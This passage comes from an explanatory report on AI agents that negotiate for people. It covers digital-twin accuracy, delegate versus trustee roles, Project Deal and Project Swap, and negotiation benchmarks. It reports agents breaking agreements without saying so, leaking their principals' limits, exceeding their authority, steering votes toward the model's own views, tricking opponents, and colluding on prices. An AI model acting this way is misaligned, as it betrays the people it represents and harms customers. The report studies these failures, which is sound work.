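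The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's and the person's answers, as a fraction of the scale. A twin that answers 6 on a 7-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Random answers averaged 0.629. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twin scored 0.748. Nearly 500 more answers from the person added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help the twins rank people relative to one another, raising the correlation between twins and people across participants from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20. That correlation is still weak, and the twins' answers were on average closer to those of the model given no information than to those of the people they represented.

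The language model accounts for only part of the error. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Answers to hundreds of standard questions may be weak predictors of what a person will do in a new situation.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. Its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and retook it two weeks later. The agents had to predict answers that the researchers had withheld.

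| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 suggests that the agents reproduce people's answers 92% as consistently as the people themselves do. That figure is flattering, because giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation. It is fairer to say that the interview and survey took the agents about two thirds of the way from the most common answer to the person's own consistency. An agent can also exceed that consistency. Someone who picks "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise will match their own earlier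 answer in only 68% of cases, while an agent that always predicts "yes" will match it in 80%.

Park and colleagues' best-informed agents agreed with the person more often (73%) than with a model that knew nothing about the person (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. The difference between the studies may be partly due to the newer model and partly due to the questions, since it is easier to predict one survey answer from other answers to the same survey than to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar experiment. Even incomplete interviews were useful. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

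The agents did poorly on the part of the study most relevant to bargaining, in which participants played five games for real money and decided how much to share, when to trust a partner and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. A long interview thus helped an agent predict a person's opinions but not how they would divide money. The agents acted more like a player who only wants to maximise earnings than the participants did, and adding interviews and surveys didn't correct this.

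### Right on average, wrong about the person

A pollster needs agents that are accurate on average, but a principal needs an agent that matches their own views. Suppose researchers built a digital twin of each resident of a town, and the twins' answers matched the town's opinions perfectly. If the researchers then shuffled the twins among the residents, the averages would be just as accurate, but each twin would represent the wrong person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this distinction to re-examine 12 behavioural studies. They find that twins can reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differ from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some of their measures, but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026)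 reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests. Models often had a low average error because they stayed close to typical scores, so they represented people with unusually high or low scores poorly.

Simulations can be poor at predicting even a group's average answers. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to create twins of the members of Pew's survey panel and repeated three surveys from early 2026 with them. The twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. The error was 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats, and 15 for Black adults compared with 12.5 for white adults. Many of the questions concerned recent events, such as military action in Iran, and the panelists' earlier answers and the model's training data may contain little information about these. Agents that represent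 people in live disputes will often face the same problem.

Representatives also have to respond to arguments as their principals would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against a 2017 exercise in South Korea, in which citizens debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from participants' records and put them in groups of six. Before any discussion, between 47% and 69.5% of the agents that took a side favoured finishing the reactors, depending on the language model, although every model had the same records. The agents matched neither the real panel's opening views nor its later changes of mind. Debating didn't consistently bring them closer to the panel than reasoning individually did.

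Principals don't reliably notice when an agent represents them badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people could instruct an agent in words or let it learn from their choices. For about three quarters of them, the agent that learned from choices was at least as accurate as the instructed one. Most people delegated to the agent they expected to do better, but those who picked the instructed agent were, on average, wrong about which was better. Helping to build an agent may make this problem worse. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people shaped an agent through interviews to trade solar power for them in a simulation. The paper warns that taking part in the design may lead to overtrust.

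A direct check is to have the agent and its principal rank the same options separately. In Project Swap, an experiment in which agents bargained for people, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agents can also be allowed to abstain. Low and colleagues explain that on Habermolt, an agent working on its own schedule joins a deliberation only if it judges that it has enough information about its user. This helps only if agents can tell when they have too little. Habermolt's agents wrote similar opinions from their notes, which suggests that they often can't.

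### Flattened groups

When an agent knows little about a person, it may treat them as a typical member of some group. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and models what they associated with new stimuli. In every domain tested, simulated members of a group resembled each other more than real members did. The prompts gave the models little more than a label such as "You are a Republican", which may explain some of this sameness.

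Adding more labels may not make an agent represent a person more faithfully. Rennard (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, concludes that models can represent only one or two dimensions of a combined identity. An agent for an elderly, disabled immigrant shopkeeper might then speak for the elderly or for shopkeepers, but not for someone who is all four. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared five models and found that they tended to portray marginalised gender and ethnic groups with less variety and more recurring patterns than other groups.

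Agents' answers vary less than people's, and personal data reduces this effect without removing it. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey, answers based on demographics had 70% of the spread of real answers, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The added data also made accuracy more equal across education groups, as the gap between the best and worst predicted groups fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7. That is no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked twice.

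Flattening can make a dispute look like a consensus. Suppose ten older residents consider a late-night bus. Seven would lose sleep and rate it at −2, while three work nights and rate it at +8. The average is +1. If each agent reports this average as its principal's view, all ten accept the bus, and a rule requiring everyone's consent fails to protect the seven. With accurate agents, the seven would have refused, and the three might have offered them something in return, such as a quieter route. These trades depend on differences between people, which flattening removes.

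### Delegate or trustee?

Even a perfectly accurate agent needs to know which version of its principal's interests to serve. It can act as a *delegate*, voicing what the person wants now, or as a *trustee*, doing what it judges best for them in the long run, even if they would disagree. Political thinkers have long debated the same choice. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his own judgement for their opinion would be betraying them, but James Madison warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

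*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as delegates and as trustees for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored the short-term and long-term effects of "yes" and "no" on that voter from 0 to 100, and a formula combined the scores. For example, if a fuel tax scores 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while no tax scores 60 and 50, then no tax wins by 55 to 50 when both terms count equally. The trustee votes for the tax if the long term counts for more than 60% of the total.

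Some of the policies, such as higher immigration, were contested, while others, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, had strong expert support. The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion, which they call its default. On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards this default. The share of votes that matched the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% under delegates to 92% under trustees.

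The change was much larger for some voters than for others. These are the shares of votes on contested policies that matched the models' defaults:

| Invented voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On policies with expert support, trustees generally voted with the experts more often. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' overall agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on open questions.

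But their experiment can't show that the trustees were better informed. On every policy with expert support, each model's default was already the expert view. A trustee that ignored the voter and followed its default would produce the same pattern, looking wise on these policies and biased on the others. A better test would include questions on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong. A language model also generated the voters, so there were no real people to ask whether the trustee had served them well.

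A delegate respects its principal's autonomy and is easy to check, because people can compare its vote with the one they would have cast. On contested questions, they have as much right to their view as the model's developer has. But a delegate repeats its principal's mistakes. If the principal misunderstands a measure, the delegate may support it even though it will hurt them. A trustee can use knowledge that its principal lacks and resist temptations they would regret giving in to, as Alice wanted her assistant to do with fast food. But a trustee is much harder to hold to account, because it can explain away any disagreement as the principal's short-sightedness. If millions of people used trustees built on the same few models, the developers of those models would gain a great deal of political influence.

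In practice, an agent meant to be a delegate can also drift into the other role, which makes the choice less clear. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins, whose only task was to answer as a particular person would, knew more than that person, reasoned more strictly and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They suggest that such systems may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

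An agent could combine the two roles by working out both votes, casting the delegate's, and telling its principal whenever the trustee's is different. Suppose a father opposes a ban on diesel vans because he thinks it won't affect the air his asthmatic son breathes. If his agent has good evidence that the ban will affect it, the agent should show him the evidence rather than vote against his wishes. If a deal has to close while he is asleep, the agent needs a rule set in advance. The rule might let it swap one parking space for an equally good one, but require it to wait for him before accepting a loss today because it predicts that he will be grateful in twenty years.

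## What results do people get when agents bargain for them?

An agent that knows its principal well can still get them a bad deal if the other agent bargains better. Most experiments on these outcomes have agents trade invented goods for points, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had them trade people's real belongings.

### A market run by agents

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's messaging platform, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. They agreed on 186 trades, worth just over $4,000 in total, from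 more than 500 listed items, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

This was one of four markets that ran at the same time with the same people. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants answered a survey about the results before learning which market was real and how the four differed. Random assignment of the models makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of a person's possessions or instructions.

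| Result | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. By the usual standard of 0.05, Opus made more deals and got better prices, but its advantages in selling any given item and in satisfaction could be due to chance.

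In one market, an Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60 and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. A broken folding bike went for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, although the same two people were buying and selling. The average item sold for about $20, so a difference of $2.50 per deal is substantial. Each person took part in five to six deals on average, so a weaker agent would cost them roughly $15, plus the missed deals.

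Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The extra deals are an advantage over other people in the same market, and that advantage might disappear if everyone had Opus. The real market, where everyone had Opus, had slightly fewer deals than the average of 196 across all four markets.

### What the participants noticed

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

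Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are at a disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the price differences. With only 28 people, a preference for Opus would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate one. Average fairness scores can also mislead, because two deals that are equally unfair to opposite sides average out at 4, the midpoint of the scale.

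But the conclusion is plausible for another reason. The participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, which nobody could do in ordinary life. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 would never find out that another agent would have got $65. People may also care about things other than price, such as clearing a closet or pleasing a colleague. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

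The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from a company that makes AI agents, and they traded cheap goods with colleagues. If their agents failed to agree, they kept what they had. A deal about a street, by contrast, also binds neighbours who never chose an agent, and if they dislike the noise it brings, they can't sell it to someone else. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that model quality affects prices in a small market, but it gives little guidance on public decisions.

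### Does it help to tell an agent to be tough?

Some Project Deal participants told their agents to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

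The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played that character in every market. But participants chose their own tactics, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in ways the analysis couldn't adjust for. An experiment with 69 people could also miss a modest effect.

### The cost of not knowing what people want

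When the Project Deal participants met to exchange their goods, one of them discovered that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to his own. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already had one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, looked at how much such gaps matter. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded to find everyone a book they would enjoy. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) puts the number of participants at 201.

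Each person ranked ten books, and their agent put only 61% of the pairs in the same order. If the mistakes were spread evenly, almost four in ten swaps that looked like an improvement to the agent would leave its principal with a book they liked less. The actual harm is probably smaller, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books that its principal likes about equally.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the participants. As an invented example, suppose the best possible distribution of the books would score 90 out of 100 for the readers' enjoyment. The best distribution according to the agents' rankings scores only 70, because some of the rankings are wrong, and the agents' actual trades score 65. The readers therefore lose 20 points to missing information and 5 to poor bargaining. Better bargaining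 could recover only the 5, because an agent that wrongly believes its principal prefers thrillers to memoirs would still seek the wrong book.

Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Loupia, using Opus instead of Haiku improved an agent's score by 0.12, while telling it to be ruthless added only 0.02. Some instructions could still do harm, since agents told to be cooperative took lower-ranked books twice as often. The re-runs were simulations, so they compare how well agents did by people's stated rankings, not whether anyone would have enjoyed the books.

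These results suggest that someone about to send out an agent would do better to spend a few more minutes on the interview than on tactics. Asking the snowboard buyer what he already owned would have prevented his mistake.

### Warm and dominant agents

Instructions mattered more in the MIT competition that Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues first described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. That paper reports about 120,000 negotiations and 253 prompt writers. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, now gives the total as more than 180,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites the exact figures as 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. The results below come from *Advancing AI Negotiations*.

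Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old, so the differences between agents came from their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other. In one of the three scenarios they haggled over a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a tenancy and a job offer, had several issues that the parties could trade against each other. The organisers measured how much value an agent won for itself, how much the two sides created together, how many turns they needed, and what impression the agent left on its counterpart.

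GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, which means being friendly and showing understanding for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often and left a better impression. In negotiations with several issues, they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents but more points overall. For example, a warm agent that reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 60 points from each would average 54 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reaches a deal 70% of the time and earns 70 points from each would average 49. Dominant agents, which push their own position more assertively, won more value in the deals they made.

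The best approach thus depends on what happens if the talks fail. A tenant who urgently needs a home should probably have a warm agent, because a slightly worse lease is better than none. Someone with several good offers can risk a tougher agent.

Most of these impressions came from questionnaires that agents filled in about other agents, so the organisers also had 259 people negotiate with the agents 1,550 times. People's ratings correlated with agents' ratings at 0.54, which suggests that warmth would make a good impression on people too, though the match is far from exact. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects, and the analysis controlled only for dominance.

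The agents also seem to have differed in how they prepared. MIT Sloan describes a high-scoring agent called NegoMate, whose instructions made it analyse its objectives, rate the importance of each issue and decide when to walk away before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing private information.

These results don't necessarily contradict Project Deal's. The competitors had days to test and improve their prompts, while most Project Deal participants probably wrote only a sentence or two about tactics. A small model may also benefit more from detailed advice than a strong one that would prepare anyway.

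### Measuring agents against the best possible result

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with two ideally rational bargainers. This comparison shows how much value the models miss, whereas a competition only shows which agents do better than others. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be.

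The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational bargainers. If profits lose value with every round, as in Rubinstein's model, this delay reduces the total by 21% to 34%. That loss is mostly theoretical for software that can exchange offers in seconds, and the researchers treat it as a stress test.

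More worryingly, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though their instructions included the formulas for calculating profits. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. A simple program that calculates each side's profit before its agent signs would have prevented all of these contracts.

The agents' instructions also specified how patient each side was. This had by far the largest effect on how they divided the profit, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce. A firm could therefore instruct its agent to be more patient than the firm itself is. Both agents in the experiment knew each other's figures, but a real opponent might not believe the firm's. One reason aggressive instructions achieved so little in Project Deal may be that they changed only how the agents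 talked, whereas patience and asking prices affect which offers an agent should accept.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 216 people with language models and with a program designed for the task. Groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns offering swaps, and the people received their gains from one of their two games in real money.

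The specialised program, a *Bayesian agent*, keeps a list of what each chip might be worth to the other players and updates it after every reply. For example, if a player refuses to give up a blue chip for a green one, the program rules out values below 50 cents for that player's blue chips. It then makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself.

Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80% of the highest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, the language models captured up to 62% and people 59%. Although their results were similar, the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but still gained the most.

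Each group in this experiment had only one kind of player. When all the agents are generous, the other agents' offers largely make up for what a principal loses on their own agent's offers. A generous agent might do much worse against a Bayesian one, but the researchers didn't test this. The experiment also used models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *PieArena* (2026) found that frontier agents now negotiate at the level of trained MBA students.

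Both studies assign the parties' utilities, which lets the researchers calculate the best possible result but also means that the agents have no real principals. High scores therefore don't show that anyone would be satisfied with the deal. The agents also never face the main problem of Project Swap, because they are given the exact preferences they should represent.

### Does the better agent win?

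When both agents come from the same developer, the stronger one usually does better. In the supply-chain study, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint profit when bargaining with a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% against the same seller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another study, in which weaker selling agents earned up to 14% less profit than evenly matched ones. In that study, one buyer's agent paid $900 for a $1,000 iPhone because it was discounted, although its principal wanted to spend $500.

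The pattern is less clear between models from different developers. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model was highly capable but did worst as a seller against other companies' models, keeping 27% of the profit, while Google's strongest model kept 48%. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained. It also found that every model did worse as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly.

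Yale University announced an analysis of the same question in December 2026, based on 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) summarises the announcement, which names neither the models nor a winner. The source is probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which also reports 15,000 negotiations among five models. In its tournament, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 played all 25 combinations of buyer and seller, each over the same 600 product listings.

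This is a good design for comparing models, because a model can't score well just by getting easier products, and poor selling shows up in the results even if the model buys well. In 200 of the listings, no price would benefit both sides, so the design also tests whether agents walk away when they should. But all five models date from 2025, so a ranking of them would be little help to someone choosing an agent now.

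More recent models still differ a great deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and haggle with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range on average, while Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style. Almost all honest negotiations that the models completed ended in a deal, so a business owner who checked only the agreement rate would have missed the gap. The suppliers that conceded least made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received less than 5% of the spending.

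The gap can be even larger when an agent has to judge whether an offer is genuine. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports a test by Slobodan Manić in which nine models shopped from invented catalogues in November 2026. Some catalogues contained a suspicious bargain, such as a $6 candle with a perfect rating among similar candles for $24 to $40. Claude Opus 5.5 never bought one in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 bought one 216 times. Across all the models, agents bought the suspicious bargain 19% of the time when the user just asked for a product and 53% of the time when the user asked for the best value. The test involved no haggling, but it shows that an instruction meant to save money can make an agent easier to cheat.

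### How a principal's traits affect the deal

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) ran an experimental market in which people wrote the instructions for agents that all used the same model. According to Qian and colleagues' summary of the study, results still varied more between these agents than between people who negotiated for themselves. The principals' demographic characteristics and the way they wrote their prompts both affected how well their agents did. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with Project Deal, where instructions made little difference.

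One possible explanation is that the two experiments collected instructions differently. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and turned each person's answers into a prompt, which may have evened out differences in how well people express themselves. When people write their own prompts, those differences can affect the negotiation. A standard interview might make agents fairer as well as better informed, although neither experiment tested this directly.

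An agent can also act on traits its principal never mentioned in the instructions. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes about 325,000 tests by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 13 models recommended products to invented users. Eight models recommended more expensive products to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost them $198 more and health insurance that cost them $284 more a month. When the user asked for the cheapest flight, Claude's price difference fell to about $20, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that cost wealthy users $208 more.

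These agents were shopping rather than bargaining, and a rich person may well want a more comfortable flight. But the same habit would cost the principal money in a negotiation, because an agent that assumes its principal can afford to pay more may concede sooner, even though the principal never gave it that reason to concede.

Hiding a user's financial details reduced the gap substantially, but hiding other details could widen it. GPT-5's gap for insurance grew by 40% when the researchers removed employment information. Agents could also guess a user's wealth from their emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was $175 when it could read only two emails and $91 when it could read the whole inbox. It almost always opened financial emails first. For a negotiation over price, a user could instead give the agent a firm limit and no access to their inbox or bank account.

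In talks over a street, a city could give every group the same model and the same interview. This would stop a delivery company from buying a better agent than the residents'. But identical models don't guarantee an even split. When Qwen models negotiated with copies of themselves in the supply-chain study, the buyer got 70% of the joint profit on average, while with OpenAI's models, the buyer got 40%. Before relying on a model, the city could run practice disputes in which the groups swap positions and see whether one side keeps getting the better deal.

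## How do agents fail the people they represent, and what limits the harm?

Giving every group the same model doesn't protect them from mistakes that all current models make. An agent may forget what it agreed to, tell the other side how little its principal would accept, or make a deal that harms someone who has no agent. It may also start with the wrong goal if it has filled gaps in what its principal said with the model's default assumptions.

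### Losing track of an agreement

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent earned points from private projects that needed particular mixes of resources. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both agents got nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only problems that each model could solve alone when it saw both agents' projects.

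Talking helped a great deal. Where the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint total with messages and 18% without them. But agents still ordered too much in 16% of all rounds, often just after settling on a split. A language model that read the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42% of these failed rounds. (Its labels matched people's only moderately well, so this figure is rough.)

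Yao and colleagues found from agents' private notes that an agent sometimes breaks a deal it proposed because it works out its order from scratch, without looking back at the proposal. Suppose there are 10 units of wood, and one agent proposes to take 6 and leave 4. The other accepts and orders 4, but the first then orders 8. In other cases, an agent noticed a more profitable plan after its partner had accepted the first one, and switched without saying so. The researchers think the models don't treat their earlier statements as limits on what they do next.

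Agents also overlooked what their projects needed. In 12.5% of rounds, both ordered the same amount of a resource, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. An equal split serves neither side well if one project needs mostly wood and the other mostly stone. Taking turns at the larger share would have suited many of the conflicts, but agents did this for all four rounds in only about 2% of the games where it could be measured.

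In a test pairing GPT-5 mini with Qwen, the researchers showed both agents all the projects in advance. The share of rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1%, but the share with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The agents also became more likely to repeat a plan that had worked but could have been better, doing so 47% of the time, up from 23%. Outside a game, full disclosure would also give an opponent information to exploit.

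A program that stores the agreed quantities and blocks any order above them would address forgotten agreements more directly. Yao and colleagues suggest such aids but didn't test them. The program would need agreements in a form it can check, which is easy for "6 units of wood" and hard for "keep the noise down". It would also hold agents to agreements they made too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of explicit proposals about what it should take, and these proposals typically came in the first message, before either side had learned anything. The two sides should therefore be able to reopen a stored agreement if they both agree.

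### Giving away the principal's limit

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models in 1,435 invented disputes and sales, such as refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits. Each principal's instructions set two thresholds. For example, a tenant's agent might be allowed to accept $400 or more of a deposit, required to ask the tenant about offers between $300 and $400, and forbidden to accept less than $300. The agents negotiated against a program with fixed rules. If an agent revealed its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and made no further concessions.

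A simple rule-based agent won an average of 70% of the available gain above its client's limit, the least the client would accept. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to zero. For example, if a tenant would accept $300 and the landlord would pay up to $500, the tenant would get $440 without that sentence and $300 with it.

Language models often disclosed their client's limit to the other side. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got $145. Depending on the model, agents disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one of the models disclosed the limit more often than they agreed to a deal that violated it, perhaps because stating a limit sounds firm.

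An agent can fail its principal by conceding too easily or by never conceding. In Liu's tests, a program that accepted the first offer went below its principal's limit in 99% of cases, while a program that never conceded drove the other side away in 97%. When a company refused to concede, the language models appealed to someone more senior only 56% of the time, although an appeal was always possible. The other side can also use its messages to manipulate an agent into acting against its principal.

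Liu counted a negotiation as a success only if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The best model succeeded in 75% of cases, the worst in 6% and the rule-based agent in 92%. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, so a principal who hears only that the agent closed a deal knows little about how well it did.

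These were fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off or set low, and leading models may do much better. The opponent was also unusually harsh, whereas language-model opponents often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A stricter set of instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and the success rate fell by 7 points. A program that checked every binding step stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but no disclosures, because it didn't read the messages.

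Another option is to store the limit in a separate program that tells the agent only whether a particular offer is acceptable. The agent then can't reveal the limit directly, but it also can't plan its concessions around it, and its pattern of offers may still give the other side a good idea of what the limit is.

### Deals that harm people without an agent

Agents can follow their instructions perfectly and still do harm. Suppose the agents of a shop and a delivery firm agree on deliveries at 5 a.m., worth $6 a day to the shop and $4 to the firm. The tenants upstairs, who have no agent, would pay $15 a day to avoid the noise. Nash's product of gains is 24, which looks good only because it leaves out the tenants. A veto can protect a represented group when the others form a coalition, but it can't protect people who have no agent in the negotiation.

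Some harms don't involve a deal. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language-model agents, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose. If each agent learns that its rival will match any price cut, neither has a reason to cut, and customers pay more although no firm agreed to fix prices.

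Inspecting agents one at a time may not reveal such problems. Baronchelli and colleagues rewarded language-model agents for picking the same name as a partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no individual agent had shown that preference.

People who speak for themselves may also lose out. Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between similar products or academic papers, some described by people and some by models. The models favoured the machine-written descriptions more than human judges did. If a model screens job applications, an applicant could be at a disadvantage just because she wrote her own letter.

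One remedy is to appoint an agent for absent parties. An agent for the tenants would refuse the early deliveries unless somebody compensated them. The shop and the firm together gain only $10, which can't cover the tenants' $15 loss, so the deal would rightly fail. But somebody has to decide who counts as affected and what they want, and because the tenants didn't hire the agent, they can't dismiss it.

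Shah and colleagues simulated repeated votes in which software delegates stood in for absent voters, and their results offer some support for the idea. But those delegates could learn from the voters' earlier choices. If nobody has asked a building's tenants what they want, their agent has little to rely on except the model's prior, so a short survey of the tenants would probably help more than a better model.

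Being represented in negotiations doesn't protect people from high prices that arise without any talks. Dealing with those prices takes an authority that watches the whole market and can intervene. Baronchelli thinks the important question is whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the power to put it right.

### Sending an agent tougher than oneself

Two people who would have settled in person may fail to settle through agents. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, because the other side then has to give way or get nothing. Economists call this *strategic delegation*.

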